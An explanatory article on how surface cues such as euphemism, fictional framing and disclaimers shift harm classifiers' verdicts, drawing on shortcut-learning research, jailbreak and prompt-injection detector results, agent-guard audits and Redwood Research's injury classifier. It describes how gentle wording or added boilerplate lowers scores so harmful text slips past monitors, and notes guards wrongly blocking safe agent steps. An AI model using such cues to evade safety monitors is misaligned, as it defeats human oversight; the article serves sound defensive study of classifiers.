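# Spurious Cues in Harm Classifiers: How Euphemism, Genre and Boilerplate Change the Verdict

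## What a harm classifier does and what counts as a misleading cue

A harm classifier is a trained model that scores how harmful a text is and flags it if the score passes a threshold. Online platforms use harm classifiers to find posts that break their rules. AI companies use them to screen the prompts people send to language models and the models' replies, and researchers use them to count how often a model gives a harmful reply. A classifier learns from examples labelled by people or other models, and it can pick up surface cues from them. A surface cue is a feature of wording, style or format, such as rude vocabulary or a stock disclaimer, that can change while the content being judged stays the same. A cue's correlation with the labels in the training data is spurious if it arises for reasons unrelated to what the labels mean. A classifier that relies on a spurious correlation may change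 its verdict when a text is reworded, even though the text's harmfulness has not changed.

### From labelled texts to a verdict

Work on a classifier usually begins with a written policy that defines harm. Annotators use the policy to label a collection of texts. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers until texts labeled "harmful" tend to receive high scores and the others low ones. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a traditional classifier is not given the policy and has to infer it from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. The classifier can learn to use any feature that separates the two groups, whether or not the policy mentions it.

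Training sets can be very large, and people label only part of them. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a training set of more than 1.19 million samples, some with human annotations and some synthetic. The team labelled the unannotated texts by combining votes from several language models, with a small hand-labelled set as a reference. They also generated pairs of safe and unsafe prompts with similar sentence structure, so that the model would not base its verdict on a harmless verb.

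Harm classifiers today include fine-tuned text classifiers, guard models and safety judges. A fine-tuned text classifier is a language model trained further on labelled texts to return a score or a category. A guard model is a language model fine-tuned or instructed to classify requests to another model, or its replies, as safe or unsafe. Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard are both guard models. gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy as input and reasons about it before giving a verdict, although OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better. A safety judge is any automatic system that labels model replies safe or unsafe, usually to score a benchmark. It may be a guard model or an ordinary chat model with a grading prompt.

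An activation probe is a small classifier that takes as input a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a text, instead of the text. The simplest version is the linear probe, which learns one weight for each activation in training. It multiplies each activation by its weight, adds the results, averages the sums over the words of the text, and converts the average to a score between 0 and 1. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that running a probe takes very little extra computation, because the monitored model has already computed the activations. Their findings informed the probes that Google uses in its Gemini models.

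Some language models return a verdict directly, but for a classifier that returns a score, someone must choose the threshold. A common method is to score a collection of harmless texts and set the threshold so that only a small, fixed share scores above it. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write this as τ = Q₁₋α, the (1 − α) quantile of the harmless scores, so α = 0.01 flags 1% of harmless texts. Deployed systems can flag a smaller share. At Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set thresholds to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. Kramár and colleagues instead picked the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of both kinds of error, with the heaviest weight on false alarms.

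A threshold chosen using one collection of harmless texts can produce more false alarms on another. Tehabsim and colleagues chose a threshold at which one detector flagged 5% of a curated set of ordinary instructions, then ran the detector on harmless prompts from real users. It flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of them, depending on which language model it monitored.

### Recall, false alarms and ranking

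Recall is the share of harmful texts that a classifier flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging a text raises both.

AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", summarises the scores without choosing a threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a random harmful text scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting as half. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) uses this form. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

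A classifier can have a high AUROC and still miss most harmful texts. Suppose it scores 1,000 harmless texts and 100 harmful ones. Twenty harmful texts get the highest scores, followed by 20 harmless texts (perhaps furious restaurant reviews), the other 80 harmful texts, and the remaining 980 harmless ones. The harmful text scores higher in 98,400 of the 100,000 possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless text (20 × 1,000 + 80 × 980), so AUROC is 0.984. If the operator allows a false-positive rate of 1%, the classifier flags ten harmless texts and 20 harmful ones, and recall is 20%. At a false-positive rate of 2%, the threshold could drop below the other 80 harmful texts, and recall would be 100%.

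Real detectors can also have a high AUROC yet miss most harmful prompts when few false positives are allowed. Tehabsim and colleagues tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. One detector had a mean AUROC of 0.962 over twelve families of jailbreak, but caught on average 17.4% of them when limited to 1% false positives and 74.2% when limited to 5%. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found the same gap with 647 indirectly worded harmful requests, after setting each threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts. A linear probe had an AUROC of 0.91 and flagged 43% of the requests, while Qwen3Guard had an AUROC of 0.85 and flagged 40%.

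Low recall can come from a ranking failure or a threshold failure, which need different fixes. In a ranking failure, the harmful texts do not score above the harmless ones, so changing the threshold will not help much. In a threshold failure, the harmful texts score above most harmless texts but below the few highest, so a slightly lower threshold would catch them but cause more false alarms. A misleading cue can produce either failure. For example, if gentle wording lowers a harmful text's score slightly, the text may fall below the threshold while AUROC barely changes.

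Researchers measure the effect of a single cue with a paired edit, which gives them two versions of a text that differ in that cue but carry the same harm. The flip rate is the share of correct verdicts that change after the edit. If someone softened the wording of the 20 harmful texts flagged in the example above, and five of them fell below the threshold, the flip rate would be 25%. The calculation excludes the 80 texts that the classifier had already missed, so a classifier with poor recall can still have a low flip rate. The flip rate therefore needs to be read alongside recall.

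A classifier's verdict can change even when its input doesn't. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) added fixed sentences before or after 600 model replies, left the replies unchanged, and compared the verdicts of eight safety judges. They also measured a noise floor, the rate at which a judge disagrees with itself on identical input. It ranged from 0.3% to 4.8% among the judges built on language models. For the noisiest judge, every flip rate (how often the added sentences changed the verdict) was below the noise floor, and they drew no conclusion about its sensitivity to style.

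### A test for spurious cues

Whether a cue is spurious depends on what the label means, so the test needs a written definition of harm and a careful person to apply it. The tester changes the cue but keeps the content the same. If the person would give both versions the same label, the cue is spurious for that text, and a classifier that gives them different labels is wrong about at least one.

Versions of this test are older than guard models. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) framed it in terms of single words, as how likely the label is to change if another word replaces the original. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues gave a formal version in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021). Let X(z) be the text as it would have been with the cue set to z. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to the cue if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for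 every pair of settings z and z′. The definition does not specify which cues a classifier should be invariant to, and Veitch and colleagues say each analyst must judge that for the problem at hand.

Word counts alone cannot show whether a cue is misleading. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, imagines restaurant reviewers who happen to like pizza, so that "pizza" and "delicious" both predict praise in their reviews and have similar statistics. Replacing "pizza" with another dish leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "delicious" may reverse it. Conversely, in a carefully balanced dataset "not" may have no correlation with the label, even though adding it to a sentence turns praise into complaint. Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness cannot be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the task.

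A correlation in the training data does not show that a trained model uses it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) studied classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. They searched the training data for suspicious patterns, had a language model remove each pattern with a minimal edit that kept the meaning, and measured how far the classifier's probabilities moved. BERT depended on nine of ten patterns, and RoBERTa, a related model trained on the same data, depended on six. A decision rule that depends on a spurious correlation is a shortcut, and it fails where the correlation no longer holds. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) discusses the example of an image classifier that recognises cows on grass but misses a cow on a beach.

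Cues differ in how much they should matter. Some are irrelevant, such as a director's name in a film review, an example from *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022). The paper describes features with two probabilities. Necessity is the chance that changing the feature would change the label, and sufficiency is the chance that adding it to a text without it would produce the label. An irrelevant cue is low on both. To check whether a classifier relies on such a cue, one can edit the cue and see whether the verdict changes, which *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls an invariance test.

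Other cues are informative but not decisive. The word "knife" may make a sentence a threat, but it also appears in thousands of recipes. A good classifier has to use the word together with its context, so an invariance test would count correct behaviour as an error. A better test keeps the word and changes its context until the correct label changes. Such tests are harder to build because the new context adds other difficulties. Joshi and colleagues tested one model on two sets of sentence pairs that shared the same misleading cue, a high overlap in words. On the pairs where the cue pointed to the wrong answer, accuracy was 93.6% in one set and 56.2% in the other, which also contained unfamiliar grammar.

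Whether a cue is relevant can also depend on the definition of harm. Qwen3Guard's policy covers insults, offensive language and depictions of violence as well as practical instructions, so removing an insult from a text can properly change its label. The same edit should not change the label under a policy that covers only practical help for attackers. The Qwen Team added a "controversial" label for texts on which policies differ, and an operator can count these as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The team reports F1, a score out of 100 that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. The largest model scored 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode on the ToxicChat benchmark, and 91.4 and 76.0 on Aegis. Some apparent classifier errors are therefore disagreements about what counts as harmful.

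### Euphemism, genre and boilerplate

A euphemism is a mild expression used in place of a blunt one. For example, "The vet put our old dog to sleep" reports a death without naming it. Euphemism lowers a text's explicitness, which Karne defines as how directly the wording states its aim, whatever that aim is. If a policy concerns only the aim, explicitness is an irrelevant cue as long as the rewording preserves the meaning. Vaguer wording sometimes loses part of the meaning, so this needs checking. Karne had both language models and human annotators confirm that the intent was the same in every version.

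Genre is the kind of text a passage belongs to, which readers recognise from marks such as chapter headings, datelines or assignment questions. "Chapter Four: the duchess raised the poisoned cup, and every candle went out" is plainly from a story. Genre is often informative, because a poisoning in a novel is invented, but adding a chapter heading to working instructions does not make them fictional. Some policies exempt particular genres, which makes genre part of their definition of harm.

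Boilerplate is stock text, such as a disclaimer, apology, author's note or advertisement, that could be attached to almost any content. For example, "This page offers general information and does not replace professional advice" could appear in a tax guide or on a page about houseplants. Most boilerplate does not affect whether the content is harmful, but some additions make a new claim, such as that the material belongs to a university course. Zhou and colleagues separate these from additions that only comment on a reply, because a critic could argue that the new claim changes the content.

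Any of these cues can lead a classifier to miss harmful text, which lets harm through, or to flag harmless text, which removes legitimate speech or denies someone an answer. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) observes that a guard can avoid every miss by blocking everything, or every false alarm by passing everything. Even a 1% false-positive rate means 10,000 wrong flags a day on a platform with a million harmless messages daily. Cunningham and colleagues report that an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers refused 0.38% of production traffic and added 23% to computing costs, and that this limited its use.

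Overall accuracy can hide both kinds of error, so researchers also measure accuracy within groups of texts that share a label and a cue. In a set of 1,000 texts, 450 might be harmful and harshly worded, 50 harmful and gently worded, 50 harmless and harshly worded, and 450 harmless and gently worded. A classifier that flags only the harshly worded texts would be right about 900 of them, or 90%. But it would miss all 50 harmful texts in gentle language and flag all 50 harmless texts in harsh language, so its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the group where it does worst, would be zero.

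## How training turns a correlated word into evidence of harm

A cue can become a shortcut only if it correlates with the label in the training data and training gives it weight in the verdict. The correlation usually comes from how people collected, labelled or generated the examples. Training gives the cue weight because doing so improves predictions on those examples.

### Where the correlations come from

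Harmful texts are rare in ordinary traffic, so dataset builders often find them by searching for alarming words. Almost every harmful example then contains a search term, while most harmless examples, which came from elsewhere, do not. Harmful texts that avoid the search terms never enter the dataset.

Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, describe a similar link between keywords and labels in data used to defend AI agents (language models that act through tools) against prompt injection. In these attacks, instructions are hidden in material that the agent reads. Li and Zhao tested models on 289 attacks designed to avoid the usual keywords and on 61 harmless technical documents that contained them. Before defence training, Llama-3-8B refused 82.7% of the attacks and none of the documents. After training with the StruQ method, it refused 37.4% of the attacks and 70.5% of the documents.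 Li and Zhao chose these examples to be difficult, so the rates are not estimates for ordinary traffic.

Correlations also arise when the two classes come from different sources. Geirhos and colleagues describe a model that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and hospitals differed in how many of their patients had pneumonia. A harm classifier could similarly learn to recognise the source of a text if its harmful examples came from a forum and its harmless ones from an encyclopaedia.

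Datasets of malicious prompts are easy to tell apart. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a simple classifier that used a language model's internal features identified which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. The directions that identified the dataset overlapped with the safety direction, which separated safe from malicious prompts. About 9.2% of the safety direction's length lay along the dataset directions, compared with 0.4% expected by chance. This overlap is consistent with a safety classifier that partly detects a prompt's source, but it does not prove that the verdict depends on the source.

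Annotation artifacts are correlations that come from how people write or label examples. A hurried annotator might mark a post as harmful because it contains a slur, even though the writer was quoting the slur to complain about it. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, modelled such habits as selective rejection. Suppose half of all texts containing some word are harmful, and a dataset builder discards each harmless one with probability r. Of every 100 such texts, the builder keeps 50 harmful ones and 50(1 − r) harmless ones, so the harmful share of those kept is 1/(2 − r), which is 50% if r = 0, 67% if r = 0.5 and 100% if r = 1. The model is meant to approximate the outcome of bias, not to describe what annotators think.

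Collecting more examples in the same way does not remove the artifact. With r = 0.2, the harmful share of texts containing the word approaches 55.6% as the dataset grows. In a sample of 100 such texts, the excess over 50% is about 1.1 standard errors and could easily be chance. In a sample of 10,000, it is about 11 standard errors, and a classifier can rely on it.

Language models now produce many training labels, as they did for Qwen3Guard. If alarming vocabulary biases the labelling model's verdicts, a classifier trained on those labels learns the same bias. Combining votes from several models removes only the errors they do not share. Gardner and colleagues make the same point about adding human annotators.

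Language models also write training texts, and each has its own habits of phrasing. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) notes that the builders of the Aegis2 dataset added 5,200 safe replies, all generated by the model Gemma-2-27B. The replies used different strategies, such as offering other help or explaining the potential harm. But if the harmful replies in a dataset come from other models, a classifier could learn to treat the generator's style as a sign of safety.

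### How a cue changes the score

Naive Bayes, one of the oldest text classifiers, shows the effect of a correlated cue most plainly. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a text is harmful equal the odds before reading it, multiplied by how much more likely its features are in harmful texts than in harmless ones. Naive Bayes assumes that features occur independently within each class, so it can multiply one ratio for each feature. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

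log-odds(harmful) = ln[P(harmful)/P(harmless)] + Σ ln[P(c | harmful)/P(c | harmless)]

Each cue c in the text adds one term to the sum. The term is positive if the cue is more common in harmful texts, negative if it is more common in harmless texts, and ln(1) = 0 if it is equally common in both.

Suppose an author's note occurs in 0.2% of harmful training snippets and 5% of harmless ones. The ratio is 0.04, so a note adds ln(0.04) = −3.2 to the log-odds of harm. If the rest of a snippet gives log-odds of +2, its probability of being harmful is 88% without the note. With the note, the log-odds fall to −1.2 and the probability to 23%. At a threshold of 50%, adding a note would get any snippet classified as harmless if its probability without the note was below about 96%.

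The value of −3.2 correctly summarizes the training data, but it is wrong for a platform where people who post harmful texts add notes as often as everyone else. The two probabilities are equal there, so the note's value should be zero. If a cue never occurs with one label, the logarithm has no finite value, so practitioners add a small constant to every count. This would matter for a dataset such as WildGuardMix, where every refusal of a harmful prompt has the harmless label.

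Logistic regression learns a similar weight by a different method. It computes the log-odds of harm as b + wc plus the contributions of other features, where c is 1 if the note is present and 0 if not. Training adjusts b and w to reduce the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label. The slope of the loss with respect to w is the sum of (p − y) over texts with the note, where p is the predicted probability of harm and y is 1 for harmful texts and 0 for harmless ones. The slope is zero when the average prediction for those texts equals the share that are harmful.

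With equal numbers of harmful and harmless snippets, 3.8% of the snippets with a note are harmful, a log-odds of −3.22. Among snippets without a note, 51.2% are harmful, a log-odds of +0.05. With no other features, the weight w is the difference between these log-odds, −3.27, which is almost the same as in naive Bayes.

The two methods differ more when cues occur together. If every author's note came with a chapter heading, naive Bayes would count the same evidence twice and subtract 6.4. Logistic regression would split a total weight of about −3.3 between the two cues. It would also give the note less weight if other words in the text already explained why snippets with notes tend to be harmless.

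The note has no single weight in a deep network. The last layer of a typical neural classifier is still a logistic regression, but its inputs are features that the earlier layers have learned, and those features can depend on combinations of words. The same note might subtract 4 from the log-odds of a passage full of dialogue and nothing from those of a numbered list of instructions. Researchers therefore have to measure its effect one text at a time, with paired edits. A deep network could also learn the intended rule, on which a note makes no difference to plainly harmful content, but whether it does depends on which rules are easy to learn.

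### Why training favours simple and frequent cues

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that most reduces the loss. When several rules fit the training data, gradient descent tends to find a simple one. This is called simplicity bias.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built artificial datasets in which several features could each predict the label perfectly. They defined a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needed to separate the classes, which was one for the simplest feature and several for others. To test which features a trained network used, they shuffled feature values across examples and measured accuracy again. Accuracy fell to 50%, the level of guessing, when they shuffled the simplest feature, but barely changed when they shuffled all the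 others.

The networks kept this preference when Shah and colleagues made the simple feature less reliable than the complex ones. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how often it points to the correct label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract and use it. The paper proves that a network with one nonlinear hidden layer is biased towards available features, while a linear network is not, and its experiments confirm that availability can outweigh predictivity. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut became more available as its correlation with the true label rose.

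An alarming word is highly available to a harm classifier because the model can detect it from one or two tokens, the pieces of text it reads. Under many policies, whether a set of instructions would work is a better guide to harm, but the model has to combine information from the whole text to judge that.

A cue's frequency also matters, because learning a frequent cue can slow the learning of other features. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) named this process gradient starvation. Each example changes the weights in proportion to its error, p − y, where p is the predicted probability of harm and y is the label. A harmful text that the classifier rates at 50% has an error of size 0.5. Once a frequent slur has raised the rating to 99%, the error shrinks to 0.01, so the text changes the weights of its other features one-fiftieth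 as much. The classifier then learns little more from the text, even though it has not learned what makes it harmful.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues calculated how large the effect can be in a simplified network. In their setup, every example of one class contains a common feature, and a fraction λ also contains a rarer one. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so either one is enough to identify the class. If λ is 0.1 and training stops when the network is 99.99% confident about examples with the common feature, its confidence about an example with only the rarer one is at most 72%. If λ is 0.01, the limit is 52%.

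They then tested the idea on photographs of cats and dogs, brightening every dog picture and darkening every cat picture. A standard network scored 100% on new pictures altered in the same way, but 43.2% on the originals. Whiskers and ears were still visible in the training pictures, but the network could classify those pictures by brightness alone.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves more generally that if two features overlap in the training examples, strengthening the dominant one weakens the network's final response to the other. The proof covers very wide networks that behave almost linearly in their weights. In a two-dimensional example, shifting the data slightly so that a nearly straight boundary could separate the classes made a network ignore the second dimension. The network still ignored it after longer training and standard remedies for overfitting.

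These results come from artificial data and images. They explain why a harm classifier might come to rely on vocabulary but do not measure how much any particular classifier does.

### Whether more data or a larger model helps

With enough training data, a model can learn a better rule than a shortcut that is right only some of the time. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) describes this as choosing the shortest description of the data. The rule with the lowest L + N·D gives the shortest description, where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D is the average number of extra bits needed per example because the rule predicts imperfectly. Suppose a keyword rule has L = 100 and D = 0.20, and a rule based on meaning has L = 2,000 and D = 0.01. The keyword rule gives the shorter description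 up to 10,000 examples, after which the rule based on meaning does.

More data can also lead a model to learn new shortcuts. If a complicated cue helps to predict the label in the training data, a large enough dataset makes it worth learning even though it will fail elsewhere. Marty and colleagues tested both predictions on images of handwritten digits, with colour as a simple shortcut and small watermarks as a complicated one. The networks switched features in the order the theory predicted. For a harm classifier, this means extra data from the same source helps only against shortcuts that fail within that data. If author's notes do mark harmless texts in that source, and the content leaves some doubt, the best predictor for the source will still use the notes.

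Experiments on model size do not give one answer:

- *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) studied image classifiers trained with extra weight on the groups where the shortcut fails. Larger models did worse on those groups. Without the extra weight, models of every size did badly.
- *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023) gave language models labelled examples in the prompt, without further training. Larger models were more likely to use a shortcut in the examples, and a single appearance could be enough.
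- *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey, reports the same pattern across several studies. One explanation it gives is that larger models are better at learning any new rule from examples, including a bad one.

The prompt experiments apply most directly to safety judges whose instructions include sample verdicts. The evidence on fine-tuning is less clear. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared three methods of further training with spurious correlations at 10% and at 90%. Performance was often, but not always, worse at 90%, and none of the tasks was harm classification.

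Some larger models may also rely less on shortcuts. In the theory of Marty and colleagues, how hard a rule is to learn depends on what the learner already knows. A language model that already represents the meaning of a request can learn a rule based on meaning with little extra difficulty, so it may need fewer examples before it stops relying on the keyword. Their experiments did not test this on language models.

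*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) found that the strength of the bias also depends on the network's design, especially its activation function, the nonlinear step applied inside each layer. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and plain multilayer networks to find which bits in a string determined the label. Longer strings made the rule harder to learn. The transformers coped better with noisy labels but had more trouble learning a complex feature that predicted the label perfectly. With a fixed number of training steps, adding new examples sometimes slowed the transformers' learning so much that their final accuracy fell. Paren did not match the two types for size, and the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters.

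### Why a test set from the same source misses the shortcut

Developers usually split one collection of texts at random, train on one part and test on the rest. Both parts contain the same correlations, so a classifier that relies on them can still pass the test. Geirhos and colleagues show this with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. A rule based on shape, position or the number of white pixels would pass a test on similar pictures. Their network had learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when they moved the shapes.

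Reliance on the author's note is even harder to detect this way, because so few harmful texts contain one. In a test set with 10,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless snippets from the same source, 20 harmful snippets and 500 harmless ones would have notes. If the classifier marked all 20 harmful snippets as harmless because of their notes, recall would fall by only 0.2 percentage points. It would also raise fewer false alarms among the 500, so the shortcut could improve the headline score. On a platform where 30% of harmful texts had notes, the same shortcut could lower recall by up to 30 points.

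A test can expose the shortcut only if it breaks the correlation. The tester can use examples from a source not used in training, or edit the cue directly. But a new source may have the same correlation, for example if the builders of both datasets searched for the same words.

### Whether a single word can be evidence

Gardner and colleagues argue that, in tasks that require understanding language, any correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. They call these tasks competency problems, and define them as tasks in which no single feature makes one label more likely than another. In their example, the word "amazing" usually accompanies praise in film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can be negated or sarcastic and would not judge a review from that word alone. A model that judges reviews this way has learned how people tend to write them.

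This definition gives a test for artifacts, which compares the share of examples containing a word that have a given label with the share expected by chance, allowing for how often the word occurs. Gardner and colleagues applied it to 28,000 words in SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Earlier work had found extreme cases such as "nobody", which is strongly correlated with the contradiction label. The new test also found common words with weaker correlations, including "for", "to" and "near".

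A trained model had learned these weaker correlations. Gardner and colleagues gave it single words as input and compared the 50 words most strongly tied to each label with the 50 least tied to it. The model's average probability for the label differed between the two groups by 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points. For a different model on a much smaller dataset, the difference was 2.2 points. Single words are unnatural inputs, and context might override their effect in longer text.

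Eisenstein replies that the definition is too broad. Even in a simple example of restaurant reviews, all the words pass its test only if every dish receives equal praise and exactly half the sentences in each class are negated. Larger grammars need more of these coincidences, so almost every word in real language would fail.

Correlations also differ in how long they are likely to last. A correlation between a dish and praise can reverse when the classifier is used on reviews by people with other tastes. The correlation between "delicious" and praise is more stable because it comes from the word's meaning. Gardner and colleagues wanted to test understanding, but they accept that using "amazing" is sensible if the goal is an accurate classifier.

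Eisenstein's reply is the more practical guide for harm classifiers. A slur or an explicit threat should raise the score under most policies, and removing its influence would make the classifier worse. The test Gardner and colleagues propose is still useful for finding words to check against the policy.

### Auditing datasets for shortcuts

Golchin and Wetter (2026) found in *Intent Laundering* that AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used collections of harmful requests, over-represent words with overtly alarming connotations.

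A more detailed audit covers tests of guard models that approve or block the actions of AI agents. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, separate three levels of evidence:

| Level | What the auditor checks | What a positive result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Label predictability | Whether a crude rule using only the cue predicts the labels | The dataset contains an opportunity for a shortcut |
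| Association with verdicts | Whether the guard blocks more often when the cue is present | The cue deserves a direct test |
| Paired sensitivity | Whether editing only the cue changes the guard's decisions | The guard responds to that edit |

At the first level, crude rules did well. In LinuxArena, a collection of agents' work on computer systems, ranking cases by the shortness of their commands separated attacks from honest work with an AUROC of 0.910. In AgentDojo-Traj, a set of individual agent steps, a rule that gave each step the usual training label for its tool had an F1 score of 90.1 when training and test steps came from the same areas of work. The rule scored 49.5 on areas held out of training, partly because few tools appeared in more than one area.

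A third dataset, AgentHarm-Traj, took its safe and unsafe steps from separate subsets, so the subset alone determined every label. Most steps were unsafe, which also inflated the F1 score. A rule that called every step unsafe scored 83.6. Harmful interactions averaged 7.3 steps and harmless ones 1.7, so the harmful ones had more influence on the result. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger counted each interaction equally, the F1 score of TS-Guard, a guard model built for this task, fell from 90.2 to 71.9.

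A crude rule can succeed even if a guard doesn't use it. Demirkiran and Ernstberger compared attacks and honest work in LinuxArena that had commands of similar length. An existing monitor's scores still separated the two well, with an AUROC of 0.896, so the monitor was not simply measuring length.

The second level concerns a tag that AgentDojo places around text injected from outside. Every unsafe step in the dataset had the tag somewhere in its history, and so did 321 of the 868 safe steps. Claude Haiku 4.5, used as a guard, blocked 74.5% of the safe steps with the tag and 0.4% of those without it. The two sets of safe steps also differed in other ways, including the user's request and the earlier actions, so the gap does not show that the tag caused the difference.

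The third level tested that directly on 64 steps, half of them safe. One edit renamed the tag but kept the text inside it, and another replaced tool names with meaningless codes. A placebo edit changed only the spacing. Each version was run three times because Haiku's decisions could vary on identical input.

Renaming the tag lowered the rate at which Haiku blocked safe steps by 16.7 percentage points, far less than the 74-point gap between steps with and without the tag. Replacing the tool names with codes raised the rate by 22.9 points, while the placebo lowered it by 3.1 points. Haiku blocked every unsafe step in all versions, but its measured accuracy ranged from 62.0% with coded tool names to 81.8% with the renamed tag.

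Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, had also blocked safe steps 10.5 points more often when they were tagged. In the paired test, renaming the tag did not change its overall blocking rate, and replacing the tool names raised it by about 1 point. A version of TS-Guard changed its decision on 3 of the 64 steps after the tag was renamed. A cue that strongly affects one guard can therefore have almost no effect on another, even in the same dataset.

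Even Haiku's changes may not all be errors. The new tag marked the text more explicitly as coming from an untrusted source, and a meaningless tool name could reasonably make a guard more cautious. Demirkiran and Ernstberger did not run a blind human review to check whether the edited steps still deserved the same label.

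## The fan fiction injury classifier

The agent-guard audits tested cues that the auditors had already picked out. Another approach is to pay people to find any texts that a classifier gets wrong, then train the classifier on them. Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, started such a project in August 2021, aiming for a classifier that would never pass a story continuation in which someone gets hurt. Its classifier missed very few injuries in ordinary stories. But after three rounds of training on failures, people could still find new failures, including some in which a plainly stated death was surrounded by gentle wording and text from an unrelated genre.

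The lab was interested in future AI systems for which a single failure could be catastrophic, and it used injuries in stories as a safe stand-in for such failures. As with most kinds of harm, nobody can define "injury" exactly in code, but ordinary readers can recognise one. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) reports the results.

### The task and the labelling rule

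The system paired a generator with a classifier. The generator was GPT-Neo, a language model that the team had trained further on fan fiction. It took three sentences of a story and produced a fourth. The classifier then scored the new sentence for injury, with the first three as context. In a process called rejection sampling, the system discarded any sentence that scored too high and drew another, up to 100 times.

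The team built the classifier by fine-tuning DeBERTa-v3-large, a text model with 304 million parameters, on 166,210 labelled snippets. Each snippet contained three sentences from a story and one from the generator.

Labellers marked a snippet as injurious if, on "the most natural interpretation of the text", its last sentence introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or showed that an injury mentioned earlier was worse than a reader would have expected. The injury had to begin by the end of that sentence and be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness, death and implied injuries all counted.

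Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, an essay about the project, reports that fan fiction kept producing odd cases and that the labellers' instructions grew to eight pages. For example, wounding a vampire counted as an injury, but wounding a zombie did not. Labellers could answer "Unsure", and the team treated those answers as injurious in training to make the classifier cautious.

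Only about 2.4% of random snippets were injurious, so the team searched for passages likely to contain violence. In one search, they looked for passages with the word "sliced" and a weapon word such as "sword", but no food word such as "bread". They then replaced the last sentence of each passage with one from the generator and had people label the result. In the finished training set, 10% of snippets were injurious.

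Searching for snippets this way is a milder version of collecting harmful examples by their alarming words, because the team removed the sentences containing the search terms and took many harmless snippets from the same searches. Still, the searches probably meant that most injuries in the training set came from fights and few from tender scenes.

### Thresholds and results on ordinary stories

The team wanted the strictest threshold that would not make the stories worse. Human raters compared filtered continuations with unfiltered ones, and a 50% preference for the filtered ones would mean that they liked both equally. The team chose the lowest threshold at which raters preferred the filtered continuations more than 48% of the time, allowing for statistical error. The thresholds for the four classifiers compared were between 0.174% and 0.208%, so a sentence passed only if its score was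 below about 0.2%. In a final check, raters preferred the filtered continuations 49.2% to 49.6% of the time.

These strict thresholds rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. That many false alarms would be too many for a filter on a public chatbot, but they are tolerable in a story generator because a story can continue in many ways and the system can generate another sentence.

To measure recall, the team collected 100,033 new snippets without searching for violence. Two people labelled each snippet, and a third settled any disagreement. The labellers found 2,447 injurious snippets. Each classifier missed two or three of them, for a recall of about 99.9%.

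The classifier's recall alone does not give the failure rate of the whole system, because the system draws more continuations for difficult prompts. Suppose that, out of 100 continuations of a fight scene, the classifier rejects 90, passes nine harmless ones and passes one injurious one. It has wrongly passed only 1% of the continuations. But the system keeps drawing until one passes, so 10% of its final outputs for that scene contain an injury.

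Ziegler and colleagues corrected for this by giving each prompt a weight of 1/p, where p is the share of its continuations that the classifier accepts. In the example, p is 0.1 and the weight is 10. They estimated that the filtered system produced an injury 0.002% to 0.005% of the time, compared with about 2.4% without a filter. The margins of error were large because the estimate was based on so few misses.

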